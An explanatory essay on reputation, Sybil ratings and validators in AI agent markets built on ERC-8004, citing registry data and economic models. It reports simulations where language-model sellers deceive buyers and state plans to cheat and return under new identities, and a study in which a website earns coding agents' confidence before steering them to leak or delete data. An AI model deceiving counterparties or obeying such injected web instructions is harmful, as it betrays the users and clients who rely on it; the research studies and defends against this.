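Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the registry's launch on each chain to 13 May 2026. They also retrieved the files these records pointed to and the fees people had paid.

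| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings citing no payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal of flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

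Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registrations, or 7 per cent, had both a valid registration file and a declared service. The number of working agents may be lower still, because a service counts as declared if the file lists it, whether or not it does what the file says. More than half the registrations on Ethereum pointed to no file. Most of those on BNB Smart Chain had a valid file, but operators had copied much of the text. One description, of a trading agent "with on-chain reputation", appeared in 49,187 registrations, almost all of them on BNB Smart Chain.

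A hiring agent should therefore give little weight to a larger total. Jin and Chen (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, analysed 386,665 identities, more than twice as many, but a count of identities is no better a guide to the number of independent operators. On Ethereum, the top 1 per cent of wallets held 58.5 per cent of the agents. Such concentration does not prove deception. An account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses, as a service registering agents for its customers would. The ledger does not record whether those addresses belong to 6,909 customers.

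*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post by OB-David on an Ethereum research forum, reports a separate count of Ethereum's registry up to 9 June. About 95 per cent of agents had no reviewer, 1,473 had exactly one, and only 179 had two or more, so most agents with any reputation owed it to one address. The post also reports that agents rarely rated each other and that most ratings came from ordinary accounts, which OB-David takes as a sign that people still drive the system. This evidence is weak, because an agent can control an ordinary account as easily as a person can.

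Few ratings come with evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. On each blockchain, at least 98.7 per cent cited neither a payment nor a task. On Base, Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments that reviewers had made but not cited. Only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever sent anyone the kind of digital-dollar transfer that x402 uses, and those reviewers wrote 5.1 per cent of the ratings.

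Ratings that cite no payment may still be genuine. A client may pay from another wallet or by another method, and a monitoring service can rate an agent's uptime without buying anything from it. But a hiring agent can't tell these ratings from invented ones. The few ratings that cite a payment are no more reliable, because the registry doesn't check the citation. On Base, the Sybil test flagged 92.6 per cent of them, the same share as for ratings with no evidence.

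Even a real payment is weak evidence of genuine use, because an operator can pay its own agent from its own wallet and get the money straight back. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) describes a group version called "usage pumping", in which colluding agents call one another repeatedly to look busy.

### Reviewers with a common funder

Every wallet needs a little of its blockchain's own currency to pay fees, so somebody has to send it the first coins. For the Sybil test, Xiong and colleagues identified who first funded each reviewer, then who first funded that sender, and so on. If A first funded B, and B first funded C, all three belong to one tree. The researchers joined trees across blockchains wherever the same address appeared, and flagged reviewers whose money led back to a shared source. They left out money from smart contracts because contracts are often shared infrastructure.

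An operator who sets up 40 wallets will probably fund them all from one place, so a common funder is a reasonable clue that wallets belong to the same operator. But unrelated wallets can also share a funder. When customers of a cryptocurrency exchange withdraw coins, the exchange often sends them from an ordinary account that serves many people, so two honest, unrelated reviewers would have the same first funder. Tracing the money further back makes this more likely, since someone who got coins from a friend may be grouped with everyone who used the friend's exchange. The study excludes smart contracts but does not mention excluding exchange wallets, and it gives no error rate.

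The size of error needed to change the conclusion can still be calculated. If the test catches every dishonest reviewer but wrongly flags a share f of the honest ones, the unflagged reviewers are all honest and make up h(1 − f) of the total, where h is the honest share of all reviewers. On Ethereum the unflagged share is 26.5 per cent, so that is also the honest share if the test makes no mistakes. If it wrongly flags half the honest reviewers, the honest share is 53 per cent.

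For honest reviewers to be the majority, the test would have to wrongly flag more than 47 per cent of them on Ethereum, 18 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 81 per cent on Base. Any dishonest reviewers that the test missed would raise these thresholds. Nobody has measured the actual error rate. In a pool of several hundred reviewers, most people who withdrew their first coins from a big exchange would probably share a funder with somebody, so an error rate of 18 or even 47 per cent is quite conceivable, but the result for Base is harder to attribute to such errors.

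Removing exchange wallets from the test would create the opposite problem, because an attacker could then escape it by funding each new wallet with a separate exchange withdrawal. A common funder is better treated as a reason to examine what the reviewers did. The paper's method section uses a suitably cautious term for a linked group, "candidate coordinated campaign", but its abstract states as fact that the flagged reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior."

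The behaviour of some groups of wallets is persuasive evidence that one operator controls them. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a contract. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. The shared-funder test alone would have missed this group because it ignores contracts. The researchers found the group only by tracing the contract's payments back to the account that had ordered them.

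On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on that blockchain, including 6,295 within 24 hours. One party almost certainly ran all 20 wallets, so their ratings should not be counted as 20 independent opinions. The party's purpose is less clear, because nearly three quarters of its scores were 70, which is oddly low for an attempt to promote an agent. It might have been an automated scoring service that used several wallets for convenience.

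Among agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones were removed, the median score fell by 11 points on Ethereum, rose by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed on Base. Scores would be expected to fall if the flagged ratings had been inflating them. Xiong and colleagues infer that manipulators on Ethereum targeted the most credible agents, because flagged ratings affected 81 per cent of rated agents with a valid file and a service. But agents that offer a working service also attract more reviewers, which raises the chance that at least one is flagged.

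After the removal, 28,425 of the 34,461 rated agents across the three blockchains, or 82 per cent, had no ratings left and therefore no score. This share depends on the test and would be lower if some of the flags were mistaken. A finding that doesn't depend on the test also casts doubt on the ratings. On Base, 11,800 rated agents had no registration file when the study ended, so clients could find no description of them in the registry and no address at which to hire them. It is difficult to see what the reviewers of most of these agents could have been reviewing.

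It is unknown whether anyone lost money. Xiong and colleagues leave this question to future research and do not show that any agent hired a bad counterparty because of a false score. Their payment figures suggest there was not yet much to steal. Among agents on Base that had received at least one traceable payment, the median total was 70 cents and the mean was $16.74. Xiong and colleagues stress that 70 cents is 259 times the cost of a rating. This shows that manipulation is cheap, but an agent's past income does not measure what an attacker would gain by changing its score. The totals also leave out payments into shared wallets and through escrow, so the real sums were probably higher. *AgentValve* (2026), a later design for authorising payments between agents, cites the missing evidence and the tiny fees as reasons not to rely directly on these ratings, which is a fair conclusion even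 without proof of losses.

### One deceiver in a used-car market

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested how buying agents respond to a seller with many names, which measurements of a registry cannot show. It simulated a used-car market in which language models acted as both buyers and sellers. Twelve sellers offered cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. Each seller knew whether a car was in poor, fair, good or mint condition and wrote a description of it. Buyers saw at most five randomly chosen listings, which showed only the description, the price and the seller's rating, and could buy at most one car per round. After a purchase, the buyer learned the car's true condition and could vote the seller up or down. A seller's rating was the share of positive votes among its last ten.

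One deceiver controlled zero, three, six or nine of the twelve sellers, depending on the run. All its cars were in poor condition, and it advertised every one as being in better condition. It wrote the listings in five styles, from formal to casual, to hide their common source. Each of its identities had a separate rating. When an identity's rating fell below 0.3, the deceiver replaced that identity with a new one, whose rating started at 0.8.

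The experiment used three buyer models, from Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT families, while Gemini 3 Flash played all the sellers. Karten and colleagues ran each combination three times with different random seeds. Three runs are enough to reveal a large effect, but not to rank buyer models with close results.

The buyers resisted the deceiver fairly well. With three false sellers, it took less than 5 per cent of the market's revenue. With nine, it took 10 to 17 per cent, although it controlled three quarters of the sellers. The buyers' caution also hurt honest trade. Bids fell from about ten per round to six as the number of false sellers rose from three to nine.

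Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while the deceiver's identities fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. A buyer that refused to deal with anyone rated below, say, 0.7 would have avoided many of the bad cars. The buyers saw the ratings next to a persuasive description and a price, but according to Karten and colleagues, they did not systematically exploit the gap between honest and deceptive sellers.

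Results with a changed prompt suggest that the buyers could have done better. The new prompt had them compare each price with the usual range for the claimed condition and weigh the description against the seller's rating and their own past purchases. With six false sellers and Gemini as the buyer, this cut the deceiver's share of revenue by roughly 30 per cent without much loss of trade. But the prompt also included the price ranges and a warning that some sellers lie, so the improvement cannot be credited to the ratings alone. Karten and colleagues also ran the market with hidden ratings, a comparison that would have shown how much the ratings helped, but did not report those results.

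The market's rules also limited what even a careful buyer could learn from the ratings. A replacement identity started with a rating of 0.8, so it would have passed a cut-off of 0.7 until enough victims had voted against it. Buyers could not recognise sellers by name and saw only five listings per round. If each seller had one listing and nine of the twelve were false, all five came from the deceiver about one time in six, and the buyer's best option in those rounds was to buy nothing.

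In one respect, these buyers had an easier task than an agent using ERC-8004. Only someone who had bought a car could vote on its seller, so the deceiver could use its extra identities to post more listings and start afresh, but not to review itself. If it had been able to add votes as cheaply as anyone can on Base, it might have eliminated the gap between honest and dishonest sellers' ratings, which the buyers in this market mostly ignored.

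## Building a good record, cheating, and starting again

Suppose the registry contained no fake ratings, and the planning agent found a contract reviewer with 212 real, satisfied clients. Their ratings would show that the reviewer had done good work on 212 contracts, most of them perhaps small. They would be weaker evidence of how it would handle a contract worth a hundred times as much, because its operator would gain more by cheating on that one.

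A good record deters fraud only if losing it costs the operator more than the fraud earns. If clients treat newcomers well, an operator can cheat and stay in business by whitewashing, which means abandoning its bad record and starting again under a new identity. A new ERC-8004 identity costs little more than the blockchain's transaction fee, so the operator's main loss is the business it misses while it builds another record.

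### Why honest newcomers pay for whitewashing

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked how much cooperation can survive when anyone can change names for free. They were thinking of auction sites and online support groups. One of their examples is a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in a chat group and moved on to other groups with new stories each time people found her out.

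In their model, the members of a large population meet in random pairs every round. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2 while the victim loses 1, and two players who cheat each other earn nothing. After each round a fixed share of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but not who is behind each name.

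If names are permanent, a simple rule keeps almost everyone honest: cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last time, and cheat anyone who broke it. The rule fails if new names are free, because a player can cheat, take a new name and be treated as a newcomer. In theory, the players could instead prevent cheating by threatening to stop all cooperation after a single offence, but one mistake or one malicious player would then end cooperation for everybody.

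A sturdier convention is what Friedman and Resnick call paying your dues. Newcomers cooperate, and established players sometimes cheat them, which puts anyone who takes a new name at a disadvantage. Cheating earns an extra 1 today, but a cheat who returns as a newcomer can lose 2 when it meets an established player. When it meets another newcomer, it gives up the extra 1 it could have gained by exploiting them as an established player. If a tenth of the players leave each round and mistakes are rare, the gain from cheating equals the loss from starting again when established players exploit newcomers in about 58 per cent of rounds. The population then earns about 5 per cent less than if everyone always cooperated.

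Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. A returning cheat looks exactly like a genuine newcomer, so any treatment harsh enough to deter cheats also penalizes newcomers. The simulated used-car market gave replacement sellers a good rating from the start, and the deceiver exploited this.

In practice, the dues newcomers face can be milder than being cheated. Friedman and Resnick mention an online market for playing cards in which the trader without a reputation had to send their cards first. A new agent might accept lower prices, or payment only after delivery. It might also start with small jobs, but in Friedman and Resnick's model this wastes more than dues that go to established players, because nobody gains from the larger jobs that newcomers don't get.

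An entry fee makes the dues explicit and lets clients trust newcomers from the first day. But the same fee is a heavier burden for some people than for others. A charge of $5,000 would keep out a student with a good contract-review agent, yet hardly trouble an operator planning to steal $50,000. Friedman and Resnick show that the best fee will often exclude some poor participants and still fail to deter the richest.

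They prefer a name that its holder cannot replace. An intermediary would issue each person one such name for each field of activity, using a type of signature that prevents even the intermediary from learning which name belongs to whom. Clients could then welcome newcomers who have such a name and distrust everybody else. But this is certification, so it still depends on an authority that can tell people apart.

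The argument also leaves out planned departures. Players in the model don't know when they will leave, but an operator who plans to close next month has little future business to lose. Friedman and Resnick point to work by Tadelis in which owners have a reason to protect a good name until the end because they can sell it. The option to sell an ERC-8004 identity could have the same effect, unless the buyer plans to exploit the name.

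### What one act of cheating earns

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, assign monetary values to these choices. They describe an agent's reputation by its level (how good its ratings are) and its maturity (how much recent evidence supports them), both measured from 0 to 1. Together, these determine v, the volume of business that clients entrust to the agent in one period.

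In the numerical work, an agent's volume of business, v, is the square root of the product of its level and maturity. An agent with a level of 0.9 and a maturity of 0.04 gets a volume of 0.19. Another with the same level but a longer record, giving it a maturity of 0.81, gets 0.85, about four and a half times as much business.

An honest agent earns a fee f on each unit of volume. A dishonest one can take a share t of the volume, after which it pays a cost R to get back into business. The market may also demand a stake equal to a share s of the volume, which the agent loses if it cheats. Locking up that money costs an honest agent a per unit of stake in each period, because it could have earned a return elsewhere. Leaving aside the cost of doing good work, the two choices pay

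cheating: (t − s)v − R

honesty: fv − asv

and the gain from cheating in that period is the difference:

[t − f − s(1 − a)]v − R.

Suppose an agent is entrusted with 100 units of business and could steal half of it (t = 0.5). It earns a fee of 5 per cent, money costs 2 per cent per period, and re-entry costs 10. Without a stake, the agent gets 40 by cheating and 5 by staying honest, so the gain from cheating is 35. Setting the formula to zero gives s = 0.35/0.98, so a stake of about 36 per cent of the volume removes the gain.

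With the same figures and no stake, cheating loses money below a volume of about 22 and becomes more profitable with every unit above it. An agent may therefore be reliable on small jobs for reasons that don't apply to large ones. *AgentValve* points out that an ERC-8004 score sets no limit on how much a buyer may entrust to an agent.

The 36 per cent figure is too low for two reasons. The model leaves out the effort an honest agent puts into doing the job well, which a cheat saves. In the model, every cheat also loses the whole stake, which would require someone to prove every offence. If a cheat had only an even chance of losing it, the required stake would rise to about 73 per cent of the volume.

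### What an honest future is worth

The comparison so far covers a single period, but the main reason to stay honest is the business that comes later. Suppose the agent values income in the next period at 95 per cent of the same income now. A steady fee of 5 per period is then worth 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100. Cheating brings in 40 after the cost of re-entry, so an agent that cheated and was never hired again would be 60 worse off.

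A whitewasher does get hired again. In a simplified model, a new identity earns nothing for some periods and then recovers all the old business at once. If there are five empty periods, repeating the cycle of cheating and rebuilding indefinitely is worth about 151, compared with 100 for honesty. Honesty becomes the better choice at nine empty periods. A longer wait for newcomers can therefore make honesty more profitable than cheating, even if the theft and the fee stay the same.

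Gatta and colleagues solve the full problem, in which reputation changes gradually and the agent also chooses how hard to work. They prove that a higher level or greater maturity never lowers the value of an agent's position. In this sense, reputation is capital that the agent can preserve or cash in.

They also compare two possible consequences of a theft. The agent either has to start again from almost nothing, or keeps its identity and has the theft counted as one more bad rating on a long record. Keeping the identity makes cheating more attractive for an agent with a good name, because more of its capital survives. Their numerical results generally support this, since a forced restart leaves fewer combinations of level and maturity at which cheating is the best choice.

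Whitewashing is therefore not always the operator's best move. If a theft goes almost unnoticed in the market, the operator will do better to keep the old name. Gatta and colleagues fix the consequence of cheating in advance, whereas a real operator could choose whichever option did it less harm. A registry has to make both options unattractive by attaching proven misconduct firmly to the old identity and limiting the initial trust given to new ones.

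### Why a better reputation can be more tempting

A better reputation gives an agent more to lose by cheating, but it also brings in larger sums that the agent could steal. Whether a better reputation makes the agent safer depends on how the gain from one theft compares with the fees it would earn over its lifetime.

The comparison is simplest when reputation changes so slowly that it is almost fixed. On each unit of volume, the agent can either steal t once or collect a fee f every period. If it values income next period at β times the same income now, the fees are worth f/(1 − β) in total. Each additional unit of business makes cheating more tempting if t is greater than this total, and honesty more attractive if t is less.

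In the example above, t is 0.5 and the fees are worth 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1, so growth makes the agent more trustworthy. If the agent valued the next period's income at 80 per cent instead of 95, the fees would be worth 0.25 and growth would make it more dangerous. Gatta and colleagues link this percentage to how often clients arrive, so the lower figure fits an agent with rare, large jobs. It would also fit an operator who expects to leave the market soon.

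The numerical results show the same reversal. With an extractable share of 0.7, a fee of 6 per cent and β = 0.9, the temptation to cheat rises with reputation, and agents with weaker records stay honest while those with stronger ones cheat. A large enough stake reverses this relationship. By the paper's formula, that happens at about 14 per cent of volume when money costs 3 per cent per period. As the researchers tried larger stakes, cheating eventually became unprofitable at every level of reputation.

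This pattern holds only when reputation changes slowly. If each period's ratings can shift the record by 10 or 20 per cent, the temptation to cheat may rise with reputation over some ranges and fall over others. The model's parameters are also assumptions, and Gatta and colleagues leave fitting them to data from real agent markets for later work. Researchers can use the model to decide what to measure, but not yet to identify which agents are close to cheating.

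### What a stake costs honest agents

To post the 36 per cent stake that removed the gain from cheating, an agent earning 5 per period would have to lock up 36, or about seven periods' fees. At a capital cost of 2 per cent, this would take about 0.7 from each period's fee, or roughly a seventh. At 10 per cent, a stake of half the volume would consume the entire fee. Gatta and colleagues exclude such cases from their analysis but warn that demanding too large a stake could defeat the purpose, because honest work would no longer be worth doing.

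Even a moderate stake can make honest agents do worse work. Good work attracts more business, but a stake makes that extra business less profitable, so the agent's best level of effort falls or stays the same. Effort also tends to fall as reputation rises, since there is less left to gain. It tends to rise with maturity, since a good score attracts more business when a long record supports it. These results assume that the agent never cheats.

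The capital cost can also weaken the deterrent. A cheat loses the stake once, while an honest agent pays to keep it locked up in every period. If those payments add up to more than the stake is worth, raising the stake can make a busy agent somewhat more tempted to cheat. In the slow-moving version of the model, this never turns an honest agent into a cheat, but the larger stake adds little protection. Paying interest on stakes would help, as would letting agents stake assets that have few other uses, though losing a token is not much of a penalty once it has lost most of its market value.

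Friedman and Resnick considered such stakes, which they call bonds, and noted that an entry fee, unlike a bond, needs no central judge. Judging is easiest when the buyer can show afterwards that the goods didn't match the description.

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a market of that kind. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on the language model GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A seller earned $4 on an honest high-quality product and $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. In one version, buyers could rely only on ratings. In the other, a seller could also back a claim of high quality with $8, and a buyer who received the wrong product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the $8. Under these rules, a seller who backs a false claim earns less on average than an honest seller once buyers challenge more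 than a quarter of such claims.

With backed claims, false high-quality sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, even though total sales rose from 357 to 462. Sellers' profits rose by about a third, and buyers' benefits nearly doubled. The protection almost disappeared when the researchers told sellers that a price war was squeezing them, with false sales averaging 8.0 with backed claims and 9.8 without. Each version ran only five times, and the results varied widely.

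The experiment is weak evidence about reputation, because the buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer and did so. Sellers therefore lost no money by getting a bad rating or by leaving a false claim without backing. A purely profit-seeking seller would have lied in every sale in both versions. GPT-4o lied in about 13 per cent of sales with ratings alone and 3 per cent when backing was available. The rules changed how these models behaved, but financial necessity can't explain the drop.

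Lei and colleagues also asked the sellers about their plans before they acted. In the ratings-only market, every seller's answers indicated that it intended to cheat before the end, and 63 per cent indicated that they planned to return under a new identity. The questions themselves may have suggested these plans, and the low rate of actual cheating is a reason not to treat stated plans as conduct. Lei and colleagues compare this with human behaviour, citing a study of eBay by Cabral and Hortaçsu in which sellers' negative feedback rose by 44 per cent before they left.

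### Help first, exploitation later

An attacker can gain from good behaviour even without a public record. An agent that follows a website's advice and finds that it works has a short private history with the site. In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a site could earn a coding agent's confidence in this way and then misuse it. In the economic model's terms, a site can gain maturity with very little effort, since a few useful pages can be enough and the operator can move them to a new address afterwards.

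The researchers built 56 simulated workplace systems, covering eight kinds of office and technical work and seven kinds of harm, such as leaking data or permanently deleting it. In each, an agent had an ordinary task and could look for help on a closed imitation of the web. The attacker's site first gave five pieces of correct advice that the agent could check for itself. It then presented a harmful action that the user had not asked for as the next step. The agent could always finish the task without that step. An attack counted as successful only if the server recorded the harmful change, whatever the agent reported.

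The attack succeeded in 86 per cent of the environments against Codex running GPT-5.5, 68 per cent against ZCode running GLM-5.3-Flash and 61 per cent against QwenCode running Qwen3.7-Plus. These figures count the attack as successful in an environment if either of two attempts worked, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. Four established attacks that offered no prior help averaged between 20 and 32 per cent. The breakdown by type of harm is less reliable because the paper gives contradictory results for one type, reporting both that ZCode failed every test and that it resisted almost all of them.

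The most informative test varied the amount of help while keeping the 56 environments the same.

| Pieces of correct advice before the harmful request | Codex | ZCode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Five | 85.7% | 67.9% |

Adding the same help to two of the established attacks also made them more successful. But the help was not enough by itself. When the researchers removed any one of five persuasive features from the site, the success rate against Codex fell to 29 per cent or less, even with the five pieces of good advice.

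Xu and colleagues call the pattern "trust-like", but write that "we cannot prove that agents develop the same trust psychology as humans" and that the experiments do not establish how a model represents trust internally or how it forms. More simply, the agent may see a sixth step as part of the same procedure after five have succeeded, or it may have got used to following instructions regardless of their source. The test varied how much help the agent received but not who gave it. A test in which one site helps and a different one makes the request would show whether the agent had come to rely on the first site in particular.

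For legal and safety reasons, the researchers put only the helpful pages on the public web. ZCode found them in 46 of 56 tasks and used them in 43. This shows that an agent can take advice from an unknown site during ordinary searches, but not how often the harmful second stage would work on the public web.

The proposed defence keeps advice separate from permission. Before any action on a list of sensitive operations, the agent must confirm that the request came from its user or a system rule, or that the user has explicitly endorsed it. It must also confirm that no safe route achieves the same goal and that the requester has permission for that operation. With these rules in their instructions, Codex and ZCode resisted the attack in all 56 environments and still completed every task. This result applies only to the attack as originally designed. An attacker who knew the rules might try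 to make a request appear to come from the user.

None of the checks depends on how helpful the site was earlier. A good record can justify reading a source's advice, but under these rules it never authorises an action. The rules offer less protection when the advice itself is harmful, as when a contract reviewer builds a good reputation and then deliberately ignores a liability clause.

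## What validators do and how dishonest ones mislead

A client can rate only what it notices. If a contract reviewer deliberately ignores a liability clause but the rest of its report reads well, the client will probably sincerely give it full marks. A validator's job is to catch what clients miss. It can also spread the cost of testing across clients. If 200 clients each spent $20 testing the same reviewer, they would pay $4,000 for 200 shallow tests. One validator could run a single thorough test for much less and share the result with all of them.

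All of those clients then depend on the validator. The reviewer that misled the planning agent had a certificate from a service that certifies everyone who pays, and the planning agent would have been safer if it had never seen it.

### The market for lemons

In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, Mittal (2026) uses George Akerlof's 1970 economic argument to explain why a market for agents needs checks of this kind. Akerlof illustrated the argument with used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car).

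An agent card or an MCP tool description explains how to call a service, but neither has a field for how often the service's answers are right. Claiming a skill is free, so a reviewer that gets 55 per cent of contracts right can publish the same card as one that gets 92 per cent right. If the market contains equal numbers of both, a hiring agent that can't tell them apart expects either to get 73.5 per cent of contracts right and pays accordingly.

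The good reviewer spends money on a better model and careful testing, but its quality barely changes the market average, so it would earn the same without spending anything. It then stops investing or leaves for a market that pays more. Other good reviewers do the same, and the average falls towards 55 per cent. If there are many levels of quality, each departure lowers the average a little and may drive out the next best reviewer.

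Errors accumulate when agents delegate to one another. If three agents in a chain are each right 85 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³). A check that caught half the errors at each step would raise this to about 79 per cent.

Validation can stop the decline if it makes false claims expensive. Say clients would pay $92 for a review from a reviewer they knew to be good, and $55 if they knew it to be poor. A poor reviewer then gains g = $37 per job by passing as good. Suppose a validator offers a certificate that costs a good reviewer h per job. A poor reviewer has to pay an extra amount c, because it must retake the test, get outside help or find some other way to cheat. Clients can rely on the certificate if

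h ≤ g and h + c > g.

The certificate must be worth buying for good reviewers but not for poor ones. If it costs a good reviewer $5, faking it must cost a poor one more than $37. When the cost to good reviewers is negligible, the condition simplifies to c > g, meaning a false claim must cost more to sustain than it brings in.

A corrupt validator removes that cost. If it sells the certificate to anyone for $20, a poor reviewer pays $20 to gain $37, and clients again have to guess which reviewers are good.

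Reputation can further discourage false claims. Mittal estimates the future loss from eventually getting caught at about pgβ/(1 − β), where p is the chance of detection in each period and β discounts future income as before. If β is 0.95 and p is 10 per cent, the estimated loss is 1.9 times g, so even occasional detection could be enough to deter a false claim. The estimate assumes that the reviewer can't come back under a new name.

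All of this is theory. Mittal ran a simulation with the same reliability figures, in which the market collapsed within a few rounds when nobody checked claims and held up when faking cost one and a half times what it gained. But no language model took part, and the simulation's results follow from its assumptions. The condition also makes an honest market possible without guaranteeing one, since no reviewer would pay for a certificate that clients ignored. A complete collapse requires clients who learn nothing from experience. A firm that hires the same reviewer every week and can see the reviewer's mistakes will pay more for a good one, with or without a certificate. The argument is therefore more convincing for one-off jobs between strangers, and for work whose faults stay hidden, than for agent markets in general.

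### How a validator can mislead

The simplest fraud is to publish a score without running the test, which lets the validator collect its fee and save the cost of the work. Anyone who repeats the test can expose this, as long as the validator has named the test it claims to have run.

A dishonest validator can mislead clients more safely by running a real test that is too easy. Suppose a contract reviewer handles 99 per cent of routine clauses correctly but only 55 per cent of unusual liability clauses. On a test with 95 routine clauses and five unusual ones, it would score about 97 per cent. For a client whose contracts contain equal numbers of both, it would handle only 77 per cent correctly. Every number in the validator's report is true, and anyone who repeats the test will get a similar score. An agent's operator can mislead clients in much the same way without the validator's help. In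 an earlier draft of ERC-8004, the operator's request links to the inputs and outputs for the validator to check, so the operator can submit only the agent's best work.

A validator can sell favorable verdicts without taking an open bribe. When agents choose and pay their own validators, lenient validators attract more customers than strict ones, and both agents and validators understand why. There may be no corrupt agreement behind any individual verdict for an investigator to find.

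A dishonest validator can also fail a good agent to help a competitor that it owns or that pays it. This is riskier for the validator than a false pass, because the victim knows its own work and has reason to complain. Under the ERC-8004 draft, only the validator that the agent's operator named can submit a verdict, which further limits the attack by preventing uninvited validators from posting failing scores.

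The same rule doesn't stop an operator from approving its own agents, because the operator can name a second address of its own as the validator. This is the same Sybil attack as the one on ratings, but a validation looks more official. The draft includes a function that averages an agent's validation scores, and the caller may choose which validators to include but doesn't have to. If an honest validator gives a reviewer 40 out of 100 and five of the operator's own addresses give it 100, the unfiltered average is 90.

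Finally, a validator may use the check as a pretext to collect confidential data. To test a contract reviewer, it might ask for past contracts and reports, which contain clients' secrets, or for an account on the operator's system. It can then keep the data and still issue an accurate verdict, so a penalty for false verdicts doesn't deter it. The operator can protect its clients by sending invented contracts and by letting the validator test a separate copy of the agent that holds no client data or access keys.

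### When the evaluator controls the payment

A false certificate influences someone else's decision. Under a newer proposal, the validator's verdict also determines where the client's payment goes. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for jobs between agents in which a blockchain contract holds the payment in escrow until the job is over.

The client creates the job and names an evaluator, the validator for that job. Client and provider agree on a price, the client deposits the money and the provider submits its work. From then on, only the evaluator can release the payment to the provider or refuse the work and send the money back. If it does neither by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the client. None of these outcomes can be appealed. The evaluator can be a person, an agent, a program that checks a proof, or the client itself.

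Crapis and colleagues argue that the arrangement protects providers because a client can't withdraw its deposit once work has begun. That protection disappears if the client controls the evaluator. A provider can turn down a job if the client and evaluator share an address, but the client can name a second wallet that looks independent. If the client can already read the submitted work, it can use that wallet to reject the work, then keep it and recover the deposit. The client also gets its money back if the evaluator gives no verdict by the deadline, and then there is no false verdict to dispute.

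An evaluator can also favour the provider. In the published example code, the evaluator receives a fee out of the payment if it approves the work and nothing if it refuses. With a 5 per cent fee on a $1,000 job, an honest refusal costs the evaluator $50. The written standard doesn't require this arrangement, and a flat fee for either verdict would remove the bias.

An operator that controls the client, provider and evaluator can fake a job history. The client pays the provider, the evaluator approves the job, and the operator gets its money back minus transaction and platform fees. The draft recommends turning completed jobs into positive signals in ERC-8004. A reputation built this way would look more credible than most of the ratings that Xiong and colleagues collected, because each entry would be backed by a real payment and an apparently independent approval.

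The *ERC-8183* draft warns that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work at will, and it recommends reputation or stakes for valuable jobs. There is little practical experience to learn from yet. In the draft's forum discussion, one participant welcomed a newcomer's project as the first production deployment the participant's team knew of.

### Does a validator only move the problem?

A hiring agent that couldn't judge the reviewer must now judge the validator, which may be no easier. Mittal calls this objection "fatal-looking" and gives several answers.

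Most importantly, a validator should publish work that others can repeat. It should state which public test it ran and with which random starting value, and sign the full transcript. Anyone who doubts the result can then run the test again instead of relying on the validator's judgment. Keeping all such statements in a public log would make fabricated results easier to find later.

Mittal concedes that re-running tests costs money and that a log doesn't reveal a biased choice of test. Publishing the questions also lets an operator prepare its agent for them. If the validator keeps them secret, outsiders can't repeat the test, and Mittal lists private tests as one of the cases where the trust problem returns in full. A validator could publish the questions only after the test, but it would then have to write new ones for the next agent.

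Mittal also argues that a corrupt validator does limited damage, because a client who trusts no validator can still test agents itself and loses only a convenience. This holds only once the client knows or suspects that the validator is corrupt. Until then, the client skips its own tests because it believes the validator has done them, which leaves it worse off than if it had no validator.

Clients can detect a dishonest validator by comparing its predictions with their own results. Suppose a validator certifies a reviewer as 92 per cent accurate when the true figure is 55. A client that becomes suspicious when six or fewer of ten jobs turn out well will catch the deception about 73 per cent of the time, and will wrongly suspect an accurately certified reviewer less than 1 per cent of the time. Smaller exaggerations are much harder to catch. Telling 92 per cent from 88 with reasonable confidence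 takes around 300 jobs with known outcomes. If faults stay hidden for years, the comparison comes too late. Mittal accepts that an agent and a validator who collude can profit until clients have seen enough results.

These replies work best for tests that take a lot of resources to run but can be repeated. For such tests, a validator saves each client substantial resources, and the chance that one sceptic will repeat the test gives the validator a reason to be honest. The strength of that reason depends on what the validator loses if somebody catches it. A client hardly needs a validator for a test it can easily run itself, and it has only the validator's word if nobody can repeat the test.

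### What a bond has to cover

Mittal also suggests that each validator post a bond, which would go to the harmed client if a repeated test showed that the validator had inflated a result. The bond works like an agent's stake, but guards against false verdicts instead of bad work.

Say a reviewer offers a validator $500 for a false pass, and there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody will prove the verdict false. If the validator keeps the bribe either way, a bond of S deters it only when the expected loss is greater than the bribe:

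0.05 × S > 500, so S > 10,000.

If a validator that is caught also loses the bribe, it keeps the $500 only 95 per cent of the time, so the bond has to exceed $9,500. *EigenAI* (2026), a design for AI computations that others can repeat exactly, applies this version of the condition to the operators who run them.

| Chance of proving a false verdict | Bond needed to deter a $500 bribe |
|---|---|
| 1% | more than $50,000 |
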